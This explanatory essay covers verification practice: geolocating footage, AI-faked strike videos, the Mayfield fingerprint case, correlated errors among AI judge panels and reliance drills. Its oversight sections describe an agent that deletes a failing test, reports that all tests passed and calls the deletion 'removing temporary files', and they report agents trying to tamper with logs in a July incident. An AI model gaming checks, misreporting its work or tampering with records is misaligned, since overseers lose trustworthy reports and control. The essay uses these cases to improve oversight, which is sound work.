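On 4 July 2025 a petrol station exploded in eastern Rome, and a video of the fireball spread on social media. BBC Verify's live page for that day, by Pengelly, Vandermeersch and their colleagues, explains how the team located the video. Suppose a reporter had first given a chatbot a still from the video, and it had answered "Via Casilina, Rome".

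The reporter first turns the answer into predictions. If it is right, maps and street-level pictures of Via Casilina should show the same road layout, the same signposts, mature trees in the same positions, and a petrol station in the direction of the flames. The reporter then looks for each feature without relying on the chatbot's description. The BBC team matched the road layout, trees and signposts, and there is a petrol station close to the flames on Via dei Gordiani. Anyone can repeat the comparison, and its value as evidence doesn't depend on who or what suggested the location.

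The more wrong a guess was, the sooner it would fail. "Athens" would fail at the first readable sign. Another main road in Rome would match the language of the signs, the number plates and the weather, because those are the same all over the city. It would fail only when the reporter tried to find that bend in the road with those trees and signposts. A feature tests a guess only if it would look different in the other likely places. Grok wrongly identified the Valencia flood photograph as Venice partly because a European number plate fits both cities.

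The date needs separate evidence because a street can look the same for years. For the Rome video, the weather matched that day's conditions, live traffic data showed closed roads nearby, and the Italian fire service had posted its own footage of the site. Upload times can mislead. Wardle notes that YouTube stamped videos in Pacific Standard Time, so a video could appear to have gone online before the event it showed.

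Small location errors are easy to miss. On the same day, Ukraine's general staff said it had struck a chemistry institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow. The BBC team saw from the footage that the fire was at an electricity substation very near the institute, and confirmed this by comparing pylons, trees and a large building with satellite images. A chatbot that named the institute would have been wrong by only a short distance.

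Sometimes investigators do not find the exact location. In a video from Kyiv, the team identified a supermarket chain by its logo, but the chain's website listed no addresses, so they reported that they had not yet found the place. A chatbot will often name a place anyway. When WITNESS staff showed ChatGPT an AI-generated video with the label "CCTV – Gaza Border", it suggested the Erez and Kerem Shalom crossings. Comparing the video with satellite images of those crossings would probably have exposed the mistake, because the scene in the video does not exist. The same comparison would not expose a forgery made from a picture of a real place.

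### Real strikes and doubtful footage

In June 2025 Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, and Israel's foreign minister posted what looked like security camera footage of the entrance gates blowing apart. The gates and the strike were real. Major news outlets used the clip, according to a report in the archive of the monitoring group Airwars, and some later removed it.

The clip was probably made with AI. DW's *Viral Evin prison blast video is likely AI fake* (2025) points out that the shrubs in it are bare, while genuine images from that June show them in leaf. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the clip contained still images of the gates from a 2021 article. Geolocation had identified the right place because the forger had apparently started from a photograph of it.

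A video of two explosions on 15 June in Tajrish, a district of Tehran, is harder to judge. WITNESS staff, writing for the Reuters Institute, call the street Borhan Street and say the video was released on the day of the strike. BBC Verify calls it Bahonar Street and dates the release to 3 July. The later date is probably right, because The New Arab's *Iran says video of Tehran strike proves Israeli 'war crime'* (2025) also says Iranian state television broadcast the video on 3 July.

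Nobody disputes that the strikes happened. But AI detection experts whom WITNESS consulted saw blurring in parts of the frame, which could mean someone had edited in new content. They also thought the blast's effect on the motorcycles and pedestrians looked unnatural. WITNESS treats the case as unsolved.

BBC Verify concluded that the video was genuine. Its journalists found that the first version to spread was a grainy recording of a screen, and that a sharper, more authentic-looking version appeared later the same day. Using videos that Iranians had posted on 15 June, they placed one explosion at a building and the other at a crossroads about 100 metres away, where a broken water pipe had flooded the road. They also found a photograph from December 2022 of a surveillance camera that would have had the same view. Hany Farid saw no sign of AI in the sharper version and noted that the flying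 cars had motion blur, which AI-generated videos usually lack. BBC Persian's *What do we see in the new video of the Israeli attack* (2025) adds a comparison with pictures of the repair work.

The case that the video is genuine is stronger than the case against it. Filming a screen at low quality can blur a genuine image, and WITNESS does not specify which version its experts examined. But the match with the aftermath is weaker evidence than it seems, because videos of the damage had been public for more than two weeks when the footage came out, and a forger could have copied them. The photograph of the camera is stronger evidence, because a forger would have needed to know about the camera or match its viewpoint by chance. The original recording from the camera's operator would be better evidence than any further work with maps.

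A careful report can keep the two findings apart. Many other videos show that explosions hit the building and the crossroads on 15 June, so that finding would still be true if this video turned out to be fake. Details that appear only in the disputed footage are reliable only if it is genuine. One is the munition visible just before the second blast, which a weapons expert told the BBC was most likely off target. Even a genuine video can mislead. NewsMeter's *Israel airstrikes in Iran destroy busy traffic junction* found that social media users later shared this one as footage of a new attack.

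### Recording the steps so that others can repeat them

Repeatability, the rule that another person with the same material should reach the same result, depends on good notes. OHCHR asks investigators to record the search terms and search engines that led them to relevant material, though not every result they looked at. For automated tools, they should record the name, version and exact input.

News organisations have not always shown this work to their audiences. Wardle cites a 2012 study which found that neither BBC Arabic nor Al Jazeera Arabic told viewers, in any of the programmes examined, whether footage from the public was verified or reliable. BBC Verify's account of the Tehran video is much more open, so an outsider can see which parts of the argument are weaker.

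Chatbot answers are hard to reproduce. *Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024) found that chatbots' answers about Russian disinformation on the war in Ukraine varied substantially, so whether a user saw a false claim depended partly on chance.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. In WITNESS's test, Gemini placed a photo of Kyiv in Los Angeles when asked, "I've read this photo was taken during the LA fires. Can you confirm?" It called the picture a "very recognisable photo" from a recent major incident there. A reporter who had asked only that question would have taken the answer for independent confirmation, although Gemini had repeated the reporter's own suggestion and added detail.

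A neutral question isn't always enough, because the picture itself can contain the false suggestion. WITNESS staff took a photograph of a shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, that had burned down in July 2025. They used one of Google's image generators to restore the building and added a timestamp of 15 October 2025, 10:45 a.m. When they asked Gemini when the photograph was taken, it cited the shadows and street activity as support for the false time. It mentioned the fire only when they asked whether the picture showed the building as it looked now. That question worked because an honest answer could contradict the timestamp.

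In a similar test, they added an Arabic sign and military uniforms to a photograph of the Valencia floods. Gemini placed the altered image in Morocco after the September 2023 earthquake. Several news outlets had published the original, so a reverse image search would have been a good way to catch the alteration.

These are individual demonstrations with models from late 2025, and WITNESS gives no failure rates. Newer models may well do better, and WITNESS staff saw some improvement. On 11 October, none of the models they tried questioned an image labelled "10 October 2025, Gaza", although there were reports of a ceasefire that day. Later tests gave more accurate answers, so a colleague who repeats the test won't see the original result.

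Investigators can solve this by making the finding repeatable, even if the lead isn't. A colleague checking the Rome video needs the still, the location and the list of matching features. If the features match, it doesn't matter that the chatbot names Naples when the colleague asks it.

### The same duties for an AI overseer

An assistant's summary of a transcript is a lead that the overseer has to check. Suppose the assistant reports that an agent deleted a failing test and then announced that all tests had passed. The evidence is the command that deleted the file, the computer's response and the agent's final message, each quoted word for word with its position in the transcript. A text search catches invented quotations but not real ones that mislead out of context, so the overseer also has to read the surrounding steps, in case the agent restored the test two steps later.

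Before analysing the log, the overseer should save the original, for the same reasons that investigators save a post, and give the assistant a copy. A hash taken when the log is saved will show whether it has changed since, but not whether the agent tampered with it earlier, as agents tried to do in the July incident at OpenAI.

The record should also include the full prompt to the assistant, any standing instructions, the exact model version, the settings and the date. "We asked Claude" is not enough, because several models share that name and a small change in wording can change the answer. If the assistant read only part of the transcript, the record should specify which part. Without these details, a colleague who gets a different answer can't tell whether the model, the question or the material changed.

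Asking an assistant to "find where the agent cheated" is like asking Gemini to confirm the Los Angeles fires. It is better to ask for a list of every command that changed or deleted a test file. When a question requires judgement, the overseer can ask separately for evidence that the agent broke the rules and for evidence that it followed them. If the assistant confidently agrees both times, its agreement is worthless, though the passages it cites may still be useful. The assistant can also supply passages without a verdict, which the Google DeepMind researchers tested with human raters.

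The transcript itself can contain the false suggestion, like the timestamp on the picture from Kut. An agent might describe a deletion as "removing temporary files", and an assistant might repeat that description. The overseer then needs to ask a question whose answer could contradict the description, such as which files the folder held before the task began.

Finding a sentence in the transcript also doesn't show that it is true. An exact quotation of "I ran all the tests" proves only that the agent wrote it, just as the real gates at Evin proved only where the picture came from. Copilot was equally definite about the searches it had invented. To show that the tests ran, the overseer has to find the command and the output the computer returned, or run the tests again.

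## Independent checks and checks that share a mistake

A second check is useful only if it can be right when the first is wrong. Two checks are independent if an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. Repetition doesn't make checks independent. When ten accounts post the same video, a reporter has only one piece of evidence, because all ten posts are false if the video is fake.

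With software, the repetition is harder to see. In *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak write that a detector's results depend on whether its training data included the kind of material it judges. They describe a suspected walkie-talkie conversation from Sudan's civil war. Detection models couldn't tell whether it was genuine, because radio speech occupies different frequencies from their training recordings. Two detectors trained on the same recordings would both be unreliable there, so a reporter would learn little from their agreement.

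Most pairs of checks fall somewhere between independence and repetition. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when both checks fail on exactly the same cases. If each of two yes-or-no checks is wrong with probability *e*, then both are wrong with probability

*e*² + *r* · *e*(1 − *e*).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared causes. (A correlation is the covariance of the two errors divided by their variance, which is *e*(1 − *e*) here, so the extra overlap is *r* times the variance.) When each check is wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong on 1% of questions at *r* = 0 and on 5.5% at *r* = 0.5. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong checks give the same answer, so nobody has a reason to look again.

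| Correlation between the errors | Both wrong | The two agree | Wrong when they agree | First check's errors that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 82% | 1.2% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 85.6% | 3.3% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 91% | 6.0% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 10% | 0% |

Correlated checks agree more often than independent ones, so they are more reassuring even though they catch fewer mistakes. Two checkers can make the same errors if they use the same material, if they learned from the same examples, or if the second knows what the first concluded.

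### The Mayfield fingerprint

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Two months later the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, after wrongly identifying a fingerprint as his. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) reconstructs how several experienced people made the same mistake.

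Spanish police had found a blue plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van near one of the stations. Only two of the fingerprints on it were good enough to use. Spain sent images to the FBI through Interpol, and an FBI examiner marked the main features of one of them. He then searched databases that held the prints of more than 47 million people. The search of criminal arrest records returned 20 candidates, and Mayfield had the fourth-highest score. His prints were there because of an arrest in his teens that did not lead to a conviction.

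None of the 20 had left the print. It belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, who was not in the database, and the search was large enough to find somebody whose fingerprint looked remarkably like his. Examiners compare the points where ridges end or split. Ten of the points the FBI used to identify Mayfield were later used to identify Daoud as well.

Up to this point the examiner had been more unlucky than careless. But the Office of the Inspector General found that after the FBI's examiners had seen as many as ten real similarities, they reasoned backwards. They used Mayfield's clear print to interpret the murky parts of the Madrid one, and found matching features there that did not exist. They also relied on tiny details such as pores, none of which later matched Daoud's finger. They counted at least 15 matching points, above the 12-point threshold that Spain and several other countries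 used.

The upper left portion of the print did not correspond to Mayfield's finger at all, and under the FBI's rule a single difference without a valid explanation excluded a match. The examiner attributed the mismatch to a second touch, possibly by another finger or another person. The head of his unit said this area gave him "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted the explanation.

Several people had nominally checked the identification. The unit head looked at the two prints on the examiner's screen and said the comparison looked good. He then chose the official verifier, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience, who knew before he started that a colleague had declared a match. Another unit head reviewed only the written report's format and contents. Two more examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences. One of them did not think the upper left part was a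 separate touch, but he did not have time to study the prints properly before handing them back, and he may have mentioned his concerns only in passing.

FBI agents watched Mayfield around the clock and secretly searched his home and office. They found nothing that linked him to the bombings and no record of foreign travel, and his passport had expired. They theorised that he had travelled under a false name, or had touched the bag in the United States before someone else took it to Spain. Meanwhile, the laboratory learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have re-examined the match more sceptically if the suspect had been a different sort of person. The agents relied on the fingerprint, and what they learned about Mayfield made the examiners less willing to question it.

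The Spanish police laboratory did its own comparison of the prints, and on 13 April the FBI learned that the result was "negativo". Two days later the FBI Laboratory was still "absolutely confident", although nobody there had found out why the Spanish disagreed. The unit head went to Madrid to argue the case, and the Spanish agreed to look again. Three teams found seven features in common but could not reconcile the differences. The pressure was even across the print, so they rejected a second touch as the explanation.

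The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May a court-appointed expert testified that the print was Mayfield's, citing 16 matching points. The same day, Spain told the FBI that it had identified Daoud. The FBI withdrew its identification and apologised. By then Mayfield had spent 14 days in custody, according to a later report by the Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General.

The three Spanish teams had worked from the same two prints as the FBI but judged them better. The identification of Daoud began with separate evidence. On 3 April, suspects blew themselves up in a flat near Madrid, and police found documents with his name in the debris. Spain already had his fingerprints because of an immigration offence. His right middle finger matched the print, including the upper left portion, and his right thumb matched the other usable print on the bag, which the FBI already knew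 was not Mayfield's.

Mayfield became a suspect because his fingerprint resembled the one on the bag. A search of 47 million people was likely to find someone with a similar print, so the resemblance was weak evidence against him. Police noticed Daoud for another reason, so comparing his prints with the one on the bag was a real test.

### The order of a candidate list

The FBI examiner stopped once he had his match and did not compare the remaining candidates, which was normal practice. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether the order of such a list affects the people who use it. (AFIS stands for automated fingerprint identification system.)

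The researchers mixed 160 marks of medium or low quality into the normal work of 23 qualified examiners, who did not know about the study. Each mark came with a list of 10 or 20 candidates. For the same mark, some examiners got a list with the true match at the top, and others got one with it just below the top, near the bottom or last. Most got a list without it, as in real casework. The examiners had to rule on every candidate, which made 55,200 comparisons.

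Examiners missed the true match in about 27% of the comparisons that included it. Its position in the list did not change that rate overall, but in quick comparisons they were more likely to miss a match lower down than one at the top. They also made 49 false identifications, mostly of candidates at or near the top. Four of these came from lists of 20 that contained the true match further down. The computer's similarity scores, which the researchers also manipulated, had little effect.

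The false identifications are the weaker part of this evidence. Dror and Wertheim classed 37 of the 49 as possible clerical errors, because the examiner had marked more than one match on the same list. The computer also puts the closest lookalikes first, so some of the clustering may reflect real resemblance. The study's rate of false identifications (0.09% of comparisons) is not a guide to police work, because its database held only about 3,000 sets of prints and therefore few close lookalikes. The finding about hurried comparisons is firmer, because the researchers moved the same matching print up and down the list.

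Some examiners have since proposed hiding the scores and shuffling the list. Examiners would then have to go through the whole list, whereas some laboratories currently let them stop at the first match. An overseer who asks an assistant for the most suspicious transcripts also gets a ranked list, and can shuffle it with almost no effort.

### Hiding the first answer

In blind verification, the second examiner receives the prints without the first examiner's conclusion. The Office of the Inspector General recommended this method after the Mayfield case, although it had not found compelling evidence that knowing the first examiner's conclusion influenced the verifier. The verifier had declined an interview and had not been required to write down his reasoning. The court's expert, who was under no pressure to agree with an FBI colleague, had made the same mistake.

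The argument from the court's expert is weaker than it looks, because the court had appointed him to review the FBI's identification and he presumably knew which answer he was checking. His error shows that examiners can make this mistake without pressure from colleagues, but not what someone who didn't know the FBI's answer would have concluded.

An algorithm's answer can have a similar effect. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), 376 volunteers rated how alike pairs of faces were, and the paper presents the results as evidence that algorithms' decisions bias the people who review them.

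Blind verification is hard to run. The FBI's rules required a second examiner for every identification. If a laboratory sends out only identifications for checking, the second examiner can infer the first one's conclusion, so the laboratory also has to send comparisons that ended in an exclusion or in no conclusion. A laboratory that makes 100 identifications a month and adds one such comparison for each of them doubles its verification work. In a small office, two examiners may still know each other's cases. Blind verification also removes only one of the reasons for a shared mistake, because the second examiner still receives the same close lookalike.

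It also doesn't stop an examiner from reasoning backwards, which one person can do alone. Linear sequential unmasking addresses this by fixing the order in which an examiner sees things. The examiner first studies the mark from the crime scene by itself and records its features, and only then sees the suspect's print. The examiner can change the first record later, within limits, but has to log each change and give a reason. The examiner then sees any other information needed for the comparison, with the most suggestive items last, and never sees irrelevant information.

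The Inspector General recommended the first of these steps, a written record of the mark before any comparison. Several fingerprint experts on a panel the FBI convened had concluded that the first examiner did not fully analyse the Madrid print before searching the database, and therefore disregarded important differences. A full written analysis would have shown which features he noted only after seeing Mayfield's fingerprint.

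Examiners have raised reasonable objections to such procedures. A clear print sometimes helps them see real detail in a poor mark, and a strict rule against revision would lose that detail. Allowing limited, logged changes is a compromise. Context can also be relevant. After the Mayfield error, some FBI examiners argued that the positions of the prints on the original bag would have shown them that the mark came from a right middle finger, not the left index finger they had matched. The Inspector General doubted that this would have prevented the error. Still, the position of a print is relevant to the comparison, so someone other than the examiner has to separate such information from irrelevant facts like the suspect's religion, which takes staff time.

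An overseer can copy both procedures with fairly little effort. For a disputed transcript, the overseer reads the passage and writes down a judgement before opening the assistant's. If the assistant's answer then changes the overseer's mind, the record shows what changed and why.

### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Developers and researchers often use one AI model, called a judge, to grade another's answers. To guard against a single judge's errors, they may use several judges and accept the majority verdict. The benefit depends on whether the judges' errors are independent.

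In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions) and one run by Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions). When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time, respectively. People would probably also match more often than that, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

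Sharing a developer raised the agreement by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

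Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured whether judges also favour models that resemble them. Their measure of similarity, CAPA, is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, CAPA is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, the same as *r* for that pair. On questions with more than two options, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, and it also takes into account how much probability each model gave to each option.

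The researchers gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions, both as multiple choice and as open questions. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how accurate the models were and how similar they were to each other. Nine judges then marked the open answers right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Much of that correlation could arise because better models also tend to resemble a good judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained.

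In one example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a Llama model's. But on multiple-choice questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A developer relying on that judge would have wrongly ranked the small Qwen model above the Llama model.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers. They note that they have shown correlation, not causation. Proving that similarity itself biases a judge would require making a model less similar without making it worse, and nobody has a good way to do that.

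Two studies from 2026 put numbers on whole panels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used nine models from seven developers. In the main test, they had to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. There were 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391. For *k* judges with average correlation *r*, the effective number of independent votes is

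*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

which here gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. More judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/*r*, about 2.6.

Even when all nine judges agreed, which happened on 319 pairs, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli calculates that independent judges of similar accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The panel as a whole was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

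Using judges from different companies hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.389 between judges from different companies, compared with about 0.44 within one company, and each of the three most similar pairs of judges came from two different companies. Some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable readings, because people disagree about many of the sentence pairs. But even on the sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only about 2.7 independent votes.

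Kohli's panel included fairly old models such as GPT-4o. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three newer ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5. On 400 pairs of answers from a standard test of judges, each model picked the better answer 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together, the three were worth only 1.4 independent votes. The formula for two checks gives a similar result: with *e* = 8% and *r* = 0.56, both judges are wrong on about 4.8% of pairs, compared with 0.64% if they were independent.

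Weaker models with downloadable weights made more errors than the leading models, but the two groups' errors were barely correlated (0.07). Adding five of the weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of its majority verdict from 90.0% to 91.5%, though the three strongest judges alone reached 93.3%. On a second test, about the safety of answers, the leading models were much less accurate, and the mixed panel beat the same three judges by 71.3% to 68.0%. Weak but different judges therefore seem to help most where strong ones are less accurate, though two tests are limited evidence.

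### What would count as an independent check on an assistant

Suppose an agent deletes a test file and calls this "removing temporary files", and the overseer's AI assistant believes it. The overseer could run a second check in several ways, some more likely than others to fail for the same reason.

The easiest check to add is a model from another developer, but it reads the same transcript with the same misleading description. Results from Hossain and colleagues suggest that its errors would overlap considerably with the first assistant's. It is probably still better than asking the first assistant again or a model from the same family as the agent. The investigators of the July incident at OpenAI, however, used an implicated model as their analyst.

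A different method can avoid relying on the agent's description. A short program could list the files in the folder before and after the run and report any that were missing. It would miss a file deleted outside that folder, but the agent's wording could not affect its result. The overseer should know who wrote the program, because if the assistant did, it may have built in its own misunderstanding of which files mattered.

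The overseer's nearest equivalent to the documents in the Madrid flat is a record that neither the agent nor the assistant produced, such as a log of file operations kept on a separate machine that the agent can't access. The overseer can use such a record to answer only narrow questions, such as whether the agent deleted a file at a certain time. Somebody still has to decide whether deleting it was cheating.

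That judgement can come from a person who has not seen the assistant's verdict. Assuming that human annotators are interchangeable, Kohli estimates that panels of them have roughly twice as many effective votes as the AI panel. But people are often less accurate than a good assistant, as the raters in the Google DeepMind experiment were.

A less accurate check can catch more errors if it is independent. Suppose an assistant is wrong on 100 of 1,000 verdicts. A second model that is equally accurate, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the assistant's, makes the same mistake on 55 of them. A person who is wrong 25% of the time, but independently, makes the same mistake on only 25. However, the person also creates more disagreements to settle. The two models disagree on 90 verdicts, while the person and the assistant disagree on 300, most of which the assistant got right. Someone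 has to settle all 300 by looking at better evidence, or the person's errors will replace the assistant's correct answers. A person who reads the same transcript as the assistant may also believe the same misleading description, and would then be less independent than this example assumes.

An overseer with limited time can save the most time-consuming checks for the verdicts that need them most. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes this for panels of judges that assess factual claims without consulting sources, because the judges could all miss the same false claim. When the risk of a shared mistake is high, the procedure uses outside evidence to check claims that the panel has accepted, instead of treating the panel's agreement as proof.

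All of these choices require measuring *r* rather than guessing it, because two judges from rival companies may share more mistakes than two from the same company, as Kohli found. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the overlap on a small set of examples with known correct answers.

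## Testing a tool on cases with known answers

A small set of cases with known answers can also show how often a single tool is wrong on the kind of material its user handles. The user collects cases whose answers they know from another source, runs the tool on them and counts the errors. Counting the errors is easier than choosing the cases and judging how much a small sample can show.

### Bellingcat's holiday photographs

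In June 2025 Bellingcat tested whether chatbots had become useful for geolocation. Its staff gave each of 20 models the same 25 photographs from their own holidays. The photographs came from every continent. Some showed signs, roads or distinctive buildings, and others showed remote countryside with few clues. The staff knew where the photographs were taken, so they didn't need a tool to establish the right answers.

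A test like this needs unpublished photographs. If a photograph is already online, a model may find the page it came from, or may have learned the photograph and its caption in training. A right answer doesn't then show that the model can work out a location from the scene. Bellingcat therefore dropped five photographs that had appeared in its June article when it repeated the trial in August 2025, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, a reprint of Bellingcat's account.

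Bellingcat scored each answer from 0 to 10. A 10 meant a correct and specific place, such as a neighbourhood, trail or landmark, and a 0 meant the model made no attempt. On this scale, a wrong guess can never score lower than no answer, although a reporter would usually prefer no answer.

The June test compared the models with Google Lens. OpenAI's o4-mini-high clearly won, but Lens beat most of the other models. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) summarizes the result as a narrow win over Lens for a few ChatGPT models and a loss for the rest. Google's AI Mode came first in the August test, which included 24 models. GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, which OpenAI had just withdrawn. In one case, o4-mini-high had identified a city street correctly, but GPT-5's "Thinking" mode chose the wrong country.

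Most of the models made something up at some point, and even the best sometimes confidently named the wrong place. One typical failure was on a photograph of a hotel on the beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Many of the older models got the country right but named Scheveningen, another resort with a Ferris wheel. The wheel at Scheveningen stands on a pier, so the dunes should have ruled it out. GPT-5 placed the beach in France, and only AI Mode got the town right.

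Google Lens is at a disadvantage with unpublished pictures because it has no earlier copy to find. Reporters often start with a picture that is already circulating, and chatbots did badly on such pictures in the test that Columbia Journalism Review reported. Bellingcat's ranking is therefore more useful for choosing a tool to interpret an unfamiliar scene than for choosing one to trace a viral picture.

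### Newer models and different scores

In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that its models were approaching "superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". Its chart *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation* compares the models' results on 6,000 photographs from a public collection with the results of people playing GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of Google Street View scenes. The players' results come from an earlier study of the game, so the people and the models were given different pictures.

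Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, responded with Bellingcat's hardest trial so far. They gave each model 52 unpublished photographs and asked for a single pair of coordinates for each. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half of the photographs within 25 km of the right spot, and several models placed at least ten within 1 km. This is a marked improvement on 2025, but a location accurate to 25 km is only a lead, since a far smaller error at Sergiyev Posad would have put the fire in the wrong building.

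The choice of score can change which tool ranks first. GeoGuessr awards up to 5,000 points for a guess, and researchers at Stanford worked out that a guess *d* kilometres off earns about 5,000 × *e*^(−*d*/1,493). A guess 2,000 km off earns about 1,310 points and one 200 km off earns 4,373, but guesses 5 km and 500 metres off earn almost the same, 4,983 and 4,998. Postma and Ramalho therefore added a logarithmic score, on which cutting the error from 5 km to 500 metres counts as much as cutting it from 500 km to 50 km.

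Fact-checkers at The Paper, a news site in Shanghai, tested six geolocation tools for *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* ("Has AI surpassed humans at geolocation?", 2026). They used ten photographs from colleagues' phones, each from a different country, with the coordinates removed. The free version of ChatGPT had a median error of 0.39 km, compared with 151 km for GeoGuessr's champion players. However, the specialist service GeoSeer and the Chinese chatbot Doubao scored more total points than ChatGPT.

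Both results can be true because a median doesn't depend on how large the worst errors are. A tool that gets seven of ten photographs exactly right and misses the other three by 5,000 km has a median error of zero and scores about 35,500 points. A tool that is always 200 km off scores about 43,700 points but never finds the right street. The first tool is generally better for an investigator who checks every answer against a map, since a location on the wrong continent is easy to reject. Someone who needs only the right region and won't check the answers is better off with the second.

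Testing a tool's answers also doesn't show how good its explanations are. Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *GeoRC*, asked three expert GeoGuessr players, including the reigning world champion, to explain how they located 500 Street View scenes. The best AI model named the right country 91% of the time, while the experts ranged from 90% to 97%. The researchers then measured how closely each explanation matched an expert's, using an F1 score out of 100. The experts' explanations averaged 57 when compared with each other, and the best model's scored 44. A language model given the location but not the picture scored 18, and some small models with downloadable weights scored only slightly higher. The models often chose a location and then invented visual details to support it. Anyone who uses a chatbot's explanations for leads needs to test the explanations too.

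### What a small sample can rule out

Suppose an overseer picks 60 of an assistant's transcript summaries at random, checks each against the transcript and finds no errors. If the assistant were wrong 5% of the time, the chance of this result would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The result is evidence that the error rate is below 5%, but the overseer can't confidently claim that it is much lower.

If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* checks is (1 − *e*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *e* gives approximately 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 60 checks find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/60, or 5%, so if the assistant has written 2,000 summaries, about 100 of them could still be wrong. If one of the 60 checks finds an error, the limit rises to nearly 8%.

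| Random checks, all correct | Error rate still possible (95% limit) |
|---|---|
| 15 | about 18% |
| 60 | about 5% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

The rule holds only if the overseer draws the sample at random from all the summaries the claim covers. Sixty short, simple summaries would set a limit only for short, simple summaries. METR's investigators also used sampling checks when AI agents analysed the July incident for them.

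Published tests often have samples small enough for sampling error to matter. In *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*, Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues tested nine models on private photographs and found that Gemini 3 Pro named the exact place 66% of the time and the country up to 95% of the time. They report using 100 photographs, but nearly all their percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 41. A score of 66% would be compatible with a true rate between about 56% and 75% if the sample was 100 photographs, or between about 50% and 78% if it was 41.

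### Testing the reviewer

A tool's error rate doesn't show how many errors get past the person using it. To measure that, someone else has to know about errors that the user doesn't, and the most direct way to arrange this is to plant them.

Airports have tested screeners on cases with known answers for more than twenty years. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of an ordinary passenger's bag. The screener doesn't know which bags will have one. If the screener flags the bag, a message explains that the threat was artificial, and if the screener lets it through, a message reports the miss. Real bombs are so rare that most screeners will never see one, so their ordinary work can't show how many they would catch. With artificial threats, the airport knows how many were added and can calculate the share that screeners caught.

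A reviewer can catch every planted error by flagging everything, so the tester also has to count false alarms on untouched items. Planted images of threats also need to vary, or screeners will learn to recognise those particular images instead of the threats.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same kind of test for people who work with AI. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly adds mistakes to an assistant's advice and sees whether the user rejects them. It first chooses what kind of mistake to plant and assesses how dangerous the drill could be. Afterwards, it checks for any harm and helps users who missed the mistakes, starting with a simple warning. Companies already run similar tests by sending employees fake scam emails.

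The simplest way to plant a mistake is to edit the assistant's answer by hand, but instructing the model to make one can also work. Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o Mini to give a false answer and make it convincing, and it attributed a heart sound to a narrowed valve when the correct cause was a hole between two chambers. Without the instruction, the model usually got the question right.

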